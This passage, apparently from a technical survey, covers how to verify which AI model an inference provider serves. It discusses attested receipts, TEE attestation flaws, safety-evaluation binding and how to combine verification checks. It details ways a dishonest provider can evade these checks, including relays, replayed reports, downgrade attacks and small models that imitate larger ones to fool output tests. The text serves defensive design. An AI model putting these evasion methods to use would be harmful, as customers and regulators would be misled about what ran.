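| t | Time | The model still had its approval when it answered, when a regulator had already withdrawn it |
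| T | Root of the activation trace | The activations in a later audit belong to this answer, when they come from a different request |

The customer chose the nonce n and so knows that the answer is fresh. A court that sees the receipt a year later did not choose n and has to rely on the time t. The owner may control the machine's clock, so a public log that records the receipt's hash is a better source for t.

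Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the attestation report in an early version contained neither a timestamp nor a random value (a nonce) from the client. Anyone who had broken into a protected machine once could have kept presenting its old report, with the stolen connection keys, from a server anywhere in the world. Meta fixed this by adding the random value that the client sends at the start of each connection.

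The trace root T has to reach the customer before the auditor chooses what to inspect. SVIP gets this order wrong. The trace root also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. A thief can sign any values, but an auditor with the weights can rerun the model and compare the activations, so the thief would have to run the claimed model over the text to get a matching trace. Liu likewise uses hardware attestation and public logs to strengthen a trace commitment, not to replace it.

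The receipt also depends on the link between K and the attestation report. A provider that controls the signing key can sign a false receipt, which is why *FlashProve-Next* rejects signed receipts. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft format for such receipts, therefore guarantees only that a receipt shows what the issuer's key attested. If the report names K, and the measured software signs only what it has computed itself, the provider cannot sign a false receipt without first extracting the key. If the report does not name K, the provider can take a genuine report from machine A and sign with an ordinary key on machine B. This attack, which *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls a relay, works when a verifier confirms that the evidence is authentic but not that it comes from the machine taking part in the conversation.

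### What the hashes have to cover

In a long conversation, p must include the earlier turns, because a provider can otherwise save work by dropping them. Simply joining the messages before hashing them would be ambiguous, since "12" followed by "3" gives the same string as "1" followed by "23". *FlashProve-Next* avoids this by recording the type and length of every part. It also links each turn to the previous one with a value that fixes the state of the conversation. If the prompt is short enough to guess, p should be a hiding commitment instead of a bare hash.

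The configuration hash is the easiest field to leave incomplete. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents a system for proving sampled parts of a model's computation, provides hashes of the main weights and of the numbers that scale the activations. It acknowledges that a registry would also have to fix the normalisation parameters, the tokenizer revision, the rule for choosing tokens and the software version.

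Hidden prompts are a practical reason to care about c. *AgentProv* (2026) compared how many tokens nine OpenRouter endpoints counted with how many the auditor had sent. Five counted extra tokens, a sign that the host had added text. Three of these counted about one extra token, one counted seven and one counted 25. *AgentProv*'s test of how a model chooses tools accepted the first four and rejected the one with 25, as did two other output tests. No one outside the host could tell whether that endpoint ran a different model or the right model with a longer hidden prompt. A receipt with separate values for R and c would have distinguished the two cases.

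### From the attested key to the encrypted session

Many services attest the connection instead of each answer. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), for example, describes an attested session between the user's phone and the TEE that uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It then matters exactly what the attestation report covers, because a TLS server proves its identity with one key, but the two sides encrypt their messages with other keys derived from a fresh shared secret.

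Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, put a hash of the server's identity key and the client's nonce in its report. *TLS and TEEs*, by the platform's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains that this proves the report is fresh and that a genuine TEE created the key. But nothing in the report depends on the shared secret, so the protection works only if the identity key never leaves the TEE. If someone extracts the key, the client can no longer distinguish the genuine service from a relay, according to *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

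Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), who had earlier found seven ways of binding a report to a connection to be insecure, set out their findings in a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. They distinguish three levels of binding. The report can be tied to the shared secret, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake (the opening exchange of a TLS connection), or to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Each level implies the ones before it. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that Cocos AI did not reach even the lowest level.

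The developers later reported in Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that a redesign had reached the second level. Sardar and colleagues list two more critical advisories for Cocos AI, both from August 2026. They doubt that any report made during the handshake can reach the third level, so they recommend attesting after the handshake, when the session's keys already exist. Trail of Bits recommends that the report cover a value derived from the handshake, and points to a draft standard that does this. Meta added a random value that stopped the replay of old reports, but in September 2026 Sardar and colleagues still listed its design as vulnerable to relays.

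The damage from a stolen key depends on how many jobs the key has. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, write T for possession of the service's credential and B for possession of the secret behind the attested key. On ordinary equipment, an impostor whose copied evidence still applies needs

T and B

If one key does both jobs, T implies B and a single theft is enough. TLSLatch instead attests the server's one-off contribution to the current session's secret, and the client withholds its data until the check succeeds. Small requests took 57 to 66 percent less time over TLSLatch than over a nested tunnel made with TNG, an existing attested gateway. TLSLatch doesn't stop an attacker who has the service's credential and also controls a TEE that the client's policy accepts.

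For model identity alone, a receipt provides much of the assurance that the connection cannot. If a relay reads the customer's request and forwards it to the genuine machine, it gets back a genuine answer and receipt. The customer loses privacy but still gets an answer from the right model. If the relay alters the answer or uses another model, the text no longer matches a. The same applies to gateways that decrypt traffic outside the protected machine, as long as they pass on the receipt from the machine behind them. A provider that extracts the signing key defeats this protection, so the physical attacks on TEEs remain just as serious.

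### What can change after the check

Launch measurements miss whatever a machine loads later. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system read some settings after the processor had taken the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used them to load malicious code while the report stayed valid. The tables that describe the hardware to the operating system had the same weakness. Meta now restricts the settings to safe values, and a new boot program checks the tables. Before releasing the system, Meta fully resolved 16 of the audit's 28 findings and partly resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were of low severity or less.

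One of the findings was that the client never compared the firmware version in the attestation report with the version in AMD's certificate for the chip. The client read the version from the report, where compromised old firmware could report a newer version than its own. The firmware cannot forge the version in the certificate, and the client now compares the two.

All of these gaps lie between the time of checking and the time of use, and Modelwrap closes only the one that arises when the server reads weights from disk. A receipt signed at 5 p.m. under a 9 a.m. attestation report can be trusted only if nothing relevant changed in between. Sardar and colleagues say that most uses need repeated attestation. A customer can request a new report at intervals and require each receipt to include the hash of the latest one.

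The processor and the GPU also need a link, since a genuine GPU report can come from a different computer. As in the nested TDX design, the software can include the GPU's report, G, in the field that the processor signs:

D = H(n ‖ K ‖ G)

The software must still confirm that G came from the GPU it is using. Without a protected connection between the two devices, D establishes which report the software received but not which GPU does the work.

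Proofs that the provider makes after answering have their own timing problem. *Seal, Then Sample* proves a replay of the computation in integer arithmetic, and cautions that this is no evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. *FlashProve-Next* likewise shows that the provider holds a suitable record of the computation, but does not identify the GPU that ran it. These limits matter little to a customer who mainly wants the claimed model's answer, provided the proof covers the exact prompt and answer in the receipt. They matter more to a regulator who wants to know what a particular machine was doing at a particular time.

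### Routers and agents around the model

A router between the customer and the host can send requests for the same model name to different companies. *KBF* collected its reference answers through OpenRouter with the host fixed for each model and fallback routing switched off. Fallback routing passes a request to another host if the first can't serve it, so customers who leave it on may be checking one host's attestation report while another host answers. They need a receipt from the machine that ran the model, because a receipt from the router can only repeat the information the router has. If the router rewrites the prompt, p will not match the customer's text, and nobody can check the receipt until the router discloses its version.

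Coding agents and similar tools make it harder to link the checks to one answer. An agent may call several models dozens of times during one task, search the web and run programs, then assemble a final answer from the results. A receipt for each call identifies the model behind each reply, but it doesn't prove that the agent reported those replies faithfully. Including the hash of the previous receipt in each new one would expose a missing or reordered call. For the customer to trust the final text, the agent's program also has to run in a measured environment.

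Even when the checks are linked, *FlashProve-Next* does not guarantee that tool results are true. Its guarantee also excludes text from other models, such as those that summarise a model's reasoning or shorten a long conversation, although the provider can commit to each of those models separately.

### From the evaluated model to the deployed one

The evaluation claim needs its own link. Ristea and Mavroudis divide a safety claim into two assertions: that a configuration passed the test, and that later users reach the same one. They call the claim *bound* if the system's name is stable wherever the claim is meant to apply. Otherwise, the claim may be true of some system, but nobody can find out which.

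Regulators faced this problem after reports in late December 2025 that the chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version later replaced it.

A working prototype of the link comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor loads an encrypted benchmark into a TEE and the developer loads the encrypted model, so neither has to show its material to the other. The TEE runs the benchmark and signs a statement with the model's hash, h, the hash of the benchmark and the score, s. Later, a TEE that serves the public loads a model only if its hash is h, and for each prompt x and answer y it signs

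h ‖ x ‖ y ‖ s

The value h appears in both statements, so a customer can connect the answer to the score without seeing the weights.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at Amazon. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Their published protocols omit replay protection, which a real service would have to add.

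The scheme also lets a developer have a quantised copy audited and then deploy the full model. The TEE makes the copy and signs a statement that connects the two hashes. This proves where the copy came from, but not that the two models behave alike. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the 4-bit version scored 51.4 percent in the TEE and the 16-bit version scored 58.9 percent on the GPU, though the two runs also used different context window sizes. A customer who cares about the evaluation claim should accept a score only for the model with the exact hash that was tested.

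A broader proposal from 2026 aims to make safety cases publicly checkable. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release.

1. The developer includes an identity hash in the name of every deployed version and runs the model deterministically, so that others can replay its results.
2. A TEE records the safety evaluation, including complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation report.
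3. The developer places a copy with the same hash in escrow and publishes it on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once public models are ahead on every risk that the developer tracks.

Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs can show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The later reveal is the most original part because it eventually gives closed models a public reference. A developer that published a false hash would know that outsiders could discover it, but they might do so only years later, after the model had gone out of use. The reveal therefore deters dishonesty better than it protects current users. For the recorded evaluation, a TEE can prove that a transcript is complete for one run, but the developer could run the evaluation five times and publish the best result. Announcing every run in a public log beforehand would make that harder. A hash in a model's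 name is still a label that the provider writes, so the customer needs a receipt whose R and c match the evaluated values.

A strict link also has a drawback, because any security patch or change to a safety filter produces a new configuration that nobody has evaluated. One way to manage this is a signed list of approved configurations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a list for a public agency that uses AI to assess funding applications. The agency signs the approved hashes of the model, the scoring criteria, the prompt template and the software, and puts them in a public log when it adopts the policy. An outside verifier compares the attestation report with the list, and the agency cannot quietly change the rules afterwards.

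*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes extending approval to systems that a developer uses only internally. It also proposes that developers commit to every checkpoint, and to the software around the model, with at least one independent body. A list of hashes can show that a configuration has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is large enough to require a new evaluation.

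### Which links existing systems make

CommitLLM comes close to the worked receipt for open models. According to LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the provider returns a compact receipt with each answer and opens the trace only if challenged. The verifier then checks the trace against the committed weights, the configuration, the conversation and the rule for choosing tokens. The software is still in development. Under *IMMACULATE*, the provider may delete the data behind its commitments after a set period if the user has not asked for an audit, so a contract should state how long the provider keeps that data.

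| System | What it links | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues) | Model hash, audit score, prompt and answer | The hardware maker; freshness, in the published protocols |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Configuration, request, answer, nonces, session and trace | Tool results; small amounts of altered computation |
| *Sable* | Weights, decoding policy, prompt, answer and client's nonce | That the committed weights are the evaluated ones |
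| CommitLLM (LambdaClass) | Weights, configuration, conversation, decoding policy and answer | Answers that nobody challenges |
| *IMMACULATE* | A reference model, and each answer's logits | Answers that nobody audits before the data is deleted |
| Private Processing (Meta) | Approved software and the user's connection | That the connection's keys stay inside the TEE |

*FlashProve-Next* has the most complete statement in the table, but "small" covers a lot at its default settings. A provider could skip just under half of the computation in any one category, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. The defaults are meant to catch cruder cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model. Lowering both limits to 10 percent would raise the number of sampled checks per response from 315 to 2,073 and make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

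## How much protection several checks add

Bindings can tie several checks to the same answer, but the verifier still has to combine the verdicts into one decision. If the hardware report passes and the output test fails, one customer will reject the answer and another will accept it. The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than the number of checks. In one study from June 2026, the same three output tests would let an impostor through at most 17 percent of the time under a strict rule and at least 86 percent of the time under a lenient one.

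### Two rules for combining verdicts

Let p_i be the probability that a given substitution passes check i. Under the strict rule, the verifier accepts only if all k checks pass. An attacker who passes all of them must have passed the hardest one, so

P(all pass) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_k)

Under the lenient rule one pass is enough, and the attacker needs only the easiest check:

max(p₁, …, p_k) ≤ P(at least one passes) ≤ p₁ + … + p_k

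These bounds hold whether or not the checks are independent. Suppose two checks each pass a bad model in 20 of 100 audits. If both err in the same 20 audits, the strict rule accepts the model 20 times. If their errors never coincide, it never accepts the model. If the checks are independent, it accepts the model about 4 times. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 is correct only in the independent case, and an adaptive attacker will look for a way of cheating that passes both checks at once.

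The strict rule can reject honest providers more often than the lenient rule does. If check i falsely rejects an honest provider with probability q_i, the lenient rule does so with probability no higher than the smallest q_i. The strict rule's probability is at least the largest q_i and at most q₁ + … + q_k, so three tests at 1 percent each can reject up to 3 percent of honest audits. The verifier can keep the total to at most 1 percent by setting each test at a third of a percent, but each test will then miss more substitutions.

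### Three output tests and one imitation

Both rules can be applied to figures from Zhang and colleagues, who showed that a small model can pass as a larger one. In one case, they presented a Gemma model with 2 billion weights as the 7-billion version. LLMmap accepted it 86.0 percent of the time, a classifier trained on ordinary chat replies 54.8 percent, and the MMD test 16.7 percent.

The study gives a separate pass rate for each test but no joint rate, so a verifier who requires a pass on all three tests could accept the imitation anywhere from zero to 16.7 percent of the time. If the tests were independent, the rate would be 0.860 × 0.548 × 0.167, or 7.9 percent. A verifier who requires only one pass would be fooled at least 86 percent of the time, and 94.7 percent if the tests were independent.

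The genuine Gemma model passed the same tests at 92.0, 98.8 and 100 percent. Requiring all three would therefore reject it about 9 percent of the time. The same calculation for the other two model families in the study gives weaker protection and more false rejections:

| Model imitated | Imitation passes all three: upper bound | The same, if independent | Imitation passes at least one: lower bound | Genuine model fails at least one |
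|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 16.7% | 7.9% | 86.0% | 8.0–9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 26.7% | 12.5% | 81.0% | 19.0–23.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 50.6% | 20.8% | 77.0% | 22.8–35.1% |

For Gemma, the 16.7 percent guarantee comes entirely from the MMD test, which never rejected the genuine model. Including the other two tests causes at least 8 percent false rejections, and nobody has measured how much protection they add. A verifier who cannot measure the joint rate may do better to run only the strongest test and use the remaining budget for more queries.

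The numbers are also rough. All the MMD percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 trials per model. With 30 trials, five passes are compatible with a true pass rate between about 6 and 35 percent, and no failures are compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 9.5 percent.

In eight of nine comparisons in the study, an imitation that had to satisfy only one test did better on that test than one that had to satisfy all three. For example, the Gemma imitation passed the MMD test 23.3 percent of the time when it faced only that test. The differences are small but consistent in direction, so extra tests seem to force the attacker to compromise, even where they don't lower the guaranteed bound much.

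A compromise is to accept any model that passes at least two of the three tests. This rule would reject the genuine Gemma model at most 1.2 percent of the time, since that model never failed the MMD test and would have to fail both of the others. But any two passes must include the classifier or the MMD test, so the upper bound on how often the imitation is accepted rises to 54.8 + 16.7 = 71.5 percent. Majority voting makes little sense when one test is much better than the others, because a model can fail the best test and still be accepted.

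Zhang and colleagues also found that the imitations were no more capable than the small models they started from. In the single-test trials, the Gemma imitation scored 38.1 percent on MMLU, while the model it imitated scored 58.7 percent. A test of ability might therefore detect imitations that pass a test of style, if the provider cannot recognise the questions.

### A separate bound for each way of cheating

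The strict rule protects against a false claim only as well as the checks that test that claim. Suppose a provider's hardware report covers the weights but not a system prompt that the server reads later, and the customer also runs an output test like *API-TAIL*. Unless the provider has a stolen key, the report will almost always reveal a smaller model loaded on the attested machine, but it will never reveal an altered system prompt. Only the output test can catch that change, and *API-TAIL* missed an added prompt in 21 percent of audits with short answers. The bound for the whole scheme is therefore 21 percent, however strong the hardware report is.

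In general, if p_i(a) is the probability that cheating method a passes check i, the attacker's best chance is at most

max over a of min over i of p_i(a)

The verifier finds the strongest check against each attack method, and the attacker picks the method for which that check is weakest. A check that doesn't test the claim counts as p = 1. Listing the methods is harder than the arithmetic, and the calculation gives no bound for a method that nobody thought of.

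The errors of NanoZK's layer proofs add up even though every proof must pass, because one false proof that passes is enough to defeat the check. The same is true of a chain of signed records from the evaluation to the answer, since one forged link is enough to break it.

### When a missing check leads to a weaker one

Many verification programs accept a weaker check when a stronger one fails. Suppose a customer's program asks for a zero-knowledge proof but accepts an LLMmap result if the proof doesn't arrive, because proof servers sometimes fail and refusing every affected answer would annoy honest customers. If outages hit 2 percent of requests at random, an imitation that passes LLMmap 86 percent of the time gets through on about 1.7 percent of requests. But the provider runs the proof server and can cause an outage on every request, which protocol designers call a downgrade attack. The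 imitation then gets through 86 percent of the time, and the proof adds no protection.

A third verdict, "unverified", avoids the problem. The customer may still use the answer for something unimportant, but the program doesn't report it as checked. FlashProve needs this verdict anyway, because its proofs arrive after the answers. The contract can also cap the share of missing proofs. If the cap is 2 percent, a provider that blames outages can hide substitutions in at most 2 percent of its answers without breaching the contract.

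Asking for a proof only when an answer fails the output test protects honest providers, but it does not reduce an attacker's chance of escaping detection below that of the output test alone, because answers that pass the test never need a proof. To reduce that chance, the verifier must also demand proofs for a random sample of answers that passed. A proof can reasonably overrule a failed output test if it covers the same claim, but an output test should not overrule a failed proof, because the proof is stronger evidence.

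### Robust combiners

Cryptographers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which they have two schemes for the same task and don't know which will prove weak. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a (1,2)-robust combiner as a construction that joins two candidate schemes into one and stays secure even if one candidate fails. More generally, a (k,n)-robust combiner is secure if at least k of its n candidates are. Signing a model's manifest with two unrelated algorithms and requiring both signatures is a (1,2)-robust combiner against forgery, because a forger would have to break both algorithms.

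Whether a combination is robust depends on the property that the user wants. In *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, Herzberg analyses the oldest trick of this kind, which is to encrypt a message m twice with different ciphers:

c = E″(E′(m))

Encrypting a message m with one cipher, then encrypting the result with a second, gives a ciphertext c. This combination is secure if either cipher is secure, provided the attacker can only get messages of its choice encrypted. It can fail if the attacker can also get any ciphertext except c decrypted. If the outer cipher is weak, the attacker might be able to wrap the same inner text in a different outer layer. The system would decrypt this new ciphertext because it differs from c, and the attacker would learn m.

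Model verification has a similar split. Requiring every check to pass is robust for soundness, provided the checks test the same claim, but not for secrecy. FlashProve hides a provider's weights, while the sampled-path audit reveals some of them, so a provider that offers both has only the audit's level of secrecy. The rule is also not robust for an honest provider, which fails if any one check malfunctions.

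Combining schemes is harder when they must protect two parties from each other. In oblivious transfer, a receiver obtains one of a sender's two messages. The sender must not learn which one, and the receiver must not learn anything about the other. Harnik and colleagues built a combiner that works if two of three candidates are secure, according to *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer*, and proved that combiners of a certain type cannot work with only one secure candidate out of two. The same paper gets stronger combiners by treating the two parties' security separately, since each party's protection may rest on a different assumption. Designers of model verification could likewise list, for each check, what would have to fail for the customer to be deceived and what would have to fail for the weights to leak.

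### Why two hashes are not twice as strong

The best-known warning against multiplying the strengths of separate checks comes from hash functions. Suppose a publisher identifies a file M by two n-bit hashes placed side by side, H(M) ‖ G(M). Finding a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash, takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a good n-bit hash, so designers expected the 2n-bit combination to require about 2^n.

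Joux (2004) proved in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* that combining two n-bit hashes, H and G, gives far less protection against collisions than their combined length suggests if H is iterated. An iterated hash, such as SHA-256, reads a file block by block and carries a running state forward. After a collision, the two versions have the same state, so an attacker can find another collision from there. Each collision doubles the number of files that share a final hash, so producing 2^t such files takes only about t times as much computation as producing two. With t = n/2, there are enough files with the same H that two of them probably also share the same G.

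TU Graz gives the total work as 2^(n/2 + log n). For two 256-bit hashes this is 2¹³⁶, compared with the expected 2²⁵⁶ and with 2¹²⁸ for a single hash, so the second hash adds 8 bits of security instead of 128. Hoch and Shamir say more bluntly in *Breaking the ICE* that concatenating several iterated hash functions does not increase their security.

The second hash still adds protection despite Joux's result. A collision in the combination is also a collision in H and in G, so the combination is at least as hard to break as the stronger of the two. Listing both hashes therefore protects a publisher against a flaw in one of them. Similarly, the strict rule for output tests guarantees 16.7 percent but not the hoped-for 7.9 percent.

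As with robust combiners, a model verification scheme in which every check must pass is therefore as good as its best check, and a claim that it is better needs separate evidence. Other parts of the theory don't carry over. The candidates in a combiner all do the same job, whereas a signature on a file and a proof of an answer establish different claims, so the verifier first has to bind them together. Cryptographic theory also treats a candidate as either secure, with a negligible chance of failure, or broken. LLMmap fits neither category, since it accepted an imitation 86 percent of the time while working as designed. No combination of such tests can be assumed to come near the low error rate of a sound proof unless somebody measures how they fail together.

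### What several layers have in common

Checks that look separate may rest on the same key, machine or program. If that shared part fails with probability c, and its failure lets a false claim through every layer, then

P(all pass) ≥ c

Suppose two checks each miss 1 percent of substitutions. If they are independent, together they should miss one in 10,000. If they share a component that an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of subverting, but are otherwise independent, they miss about 0.51 percent, or roughly 50 times as many. Adding more checks that use the same component cannot bring the figure below 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows how likely an attacker is to subvert the shared component, but the example shows that once that component is the largest risk, replacing it helps more than adding another check.

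The report on the running server, the key that signs each receipt and the *Attestable Audits* statement about a model's test score may all depend on one processor vendor. Someone with a stolen attestation key could then forge all three. Using two vendors helps only if both must vouch for the same fact, for example by having an AMD server and an Intel server each compute the same answer, which roughly doubles the cost. Running the safety evaluation on AMD hardware and the public service on Intel hardware weakens protection, because the evaluation claim then needs both reports to be genuine and an attacker can choose which vendor to attack.

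The MMD test, the rank test and the activation audits all compare the provider's model with a copy that the verifier considers genuine. If the verifier and the provider both downloaded the same tampered copy, the provider will pass every comparison. An accidental error in the verifier's copy, such as a faulty conversion to a different precision, is more likely and would make several tests reject an honest provider at once. Those rejections would look like strong evidence because they agree. Checking the copy against the developer's signed manifest removes most of this risk.

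Customers will probably run all the checks through one application that shows a single tick or cross. A bug or malicious update in that application can make it show a tick even when every check fails. Running both of FlashProve's verifiers does not protect against this. The danger is greatest if the provider supplies the application. For important audits, two organisations should run separately written software and compare their results.

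### A weakness in deployed cryptography

The shared signing algorithm went from a theoretical concern to a practical one in December 2026. On 2 December, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. A day later, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

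Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product would not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. They also brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Since two laboratories made such discoveries separately, others may be able to do so too.

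Nobody outside a small group knows whether any signature scheme or hash function used in model verification is broken. A verifier can still work out in advance which layers would fail if a given algorithm were broken. Here, "conventional signatures" means the RSA and elliptic-curve schemes that predate the post-quantum standards.

| Layer | Where it relies on conventional signatures | Where it relies on hashes |
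|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | The publisher's signature and certificate | The manifest, Merkle trees and public log |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's report and the maker's certificates | The launch measurement and checks on disk blocks |
| Signed receipts | The signature on each receipt | The fields for the weights, prompt and answer |
| FlashProve | Not in the proof; perhaps in how the user obtained the commitment | The commitment and the random challenges |
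| Sampled activations | Not in the openings; perhaps in how the user received the root | The Merkle root and its openings |
| Output tests | None of their own | None of their own |

NanoZK fits neither column because its commitments rely directly on discrete logarithms. Most of these layers also reach the user over TLS, which usually identifies the server by a conventional signature.

The entries marked "perhaps" are easy to miss. A FlashProve user must first obtain the right commitment. If it arrives in a manifest with a conventional signature, someone who can forge that signature can supply a commitment to a different model, and every later proof will pass. Publishing the commitment in several places that users can compare is an easy precaution.

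Layers also differ in how fast their owners can change algorithms. A publisher can re-sign its manifests in an afternoon. A chip maker has to change the firmware or hardware that signs attestation reports, and the certificates behind it, on servers that customers already own. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes the ability to change algorithms part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. In model verification, the new algorithm should replace the old one, because a program that accepts either an old or a new signature lets a forger use whichever is weaker.

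Requiring both signatures for a few years is safer than relying on the new one alone. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards after assessing the research Anthropic published a few days before the joint statement, which concerned a different, theoretical attack. But newer schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. A verifier that required both HAWK and a conventional signature would still have been protected by the conventional one.

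If a signature algorithm is broken in 2028, a forger could produce a receipt dated 2026 with a valid signature. A public log can expose the forgery if an outsider saved the log's root hash in 2026, because nobody can later add a receipt under that root without also breaking the hash function. Here the signature and the hash do protect each other, but only for receipts that someone logged at the time.

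### RAND's six layers

Arms-control researchers have gone further in choosing layers that have little in common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. For instance, an agreement might allow wide deployment of a powerful model only after specified risk tests. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declarations about its uses of AI chips are accurate, that the models involved have the required properties, and that the state has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

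The paper proposes six "largely independent" layers, and a full version of each should be able to verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the AI chips produce about their own work | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, copied by devices that both sides have inspected | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
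| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with partial reruns of declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Hard for third parties to verify |

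These layers are more independent of each other than several signatures or several output tests would be, because their evidence comes from different physical processes and different people. For example, a backdoor in an AI chip does not change the reading on a power meter outside it, and forging that reading does not stop an engineer from reporting what they know.

The layers are not fully independent. The whistleblower and interview layers both fail if a state keeps the violation within a small, loyal group, which also makes intelligence work harder. The network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so using one cluster for both would create a shared dependency. If each layer misses a violation half the time, six independent layers would all miss it 1.6 percent of the time. That rises to 6.3 percent if the three personnel layers (whistleblowers, interviews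 and intelligence) always fail together, and to 12.5 percent if the taps and sensors also always fail as a pair. Without any assumption about independence, the chance of a miss could be as high as 50 percent.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress, and note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The personnel layers could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. A provider that diverts one request in ten to a smaller model would be far below that scale.

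A commercial customer could adopt the personnel layers more easily than the sensors. An engineer who configures a router to send requests for an expensive model to a cheap one knows about the substitution, and a contract or a law can protect that engineer for reporting it. Such a report doesn't depend on a signing key, processor or reference copy, but someone must be willing to make it, and changing a router may take only one or two people.

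## Testing a layered scheme against an attacker who knows it

The bound on a layered scheme depends on how often each way of cheating passes each check. Researchers usually measure those rates on substitutes that were not built to deceive the check. For example, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents DFA, an output test that uses five questions and 250 requests per audit. DFA detected a high share of substitutions across all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. The study also examines the cost of an audit and the effect of changed settings, but it does not examine a provider that has read the paper and adapted its model.

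Rates measured on such substitutes are of little use for predicting how a scheme will perform against someone who searches for a failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a failure. An attacker doesn't pick cases at random and may need only one failure.

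### What a test must state in advance

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without that statement, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the verifier's software. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, adds to this list the defence's exact configuration, the model version, the number of queries allowed and what the attacker can observe. Under its rules, a study that tests one fixed attack on one fixed defence supports no claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

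Zhang and colleagues, whose imitation study supplied the pass rates for Gemma, assumed that the provider knew how the test scored answers and what family of questions it used, but not the exact questions. A test of a layered scheme should assume that the attacker also knows how the verifier links the checks, combines their results and responds to a missing proof.

Attackers differ in how much of the system they control. A gateway handles only the traffic, while an intruder may control the serving software but not the hardware. A provider may own the machine, its clock and the building. A scheme that stops a gateway may fail against a provider, so evaluators should state which attacker each result applies to.

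A provider that learns which answers failed an audit can adjust before the next one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares audits for models switched partway through a conversation and lists whether the relay can see each audit.

The attacker's budget should reflect what cheating is worth. If a substitution saves a tenth of a cent per request and the service handles a million requests a day, the provider gains 1,000 dollars a day and would recover a 30,000-dollar investment within a month. By comparison, Liu spent 32 cents on the closest imitation of a feature trace. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) would give the attacker ample computing power from the start. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within 24 hours lacks the kind of computational security that cryptography offers.

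Finally, the test must define success. Zhang and colleagues require the substitute to pass the test, remain useful for ordinary requests and cost little to make. With audits and fines, a provider that spends K on preparing a substitute comes out ahead over N substituted requests if

N·(Δ − a·d·F) > K

As before, Δ is the saving per request, a is the share of requests audited, d is the chance that an audit detects a substitution, and F is the fine.

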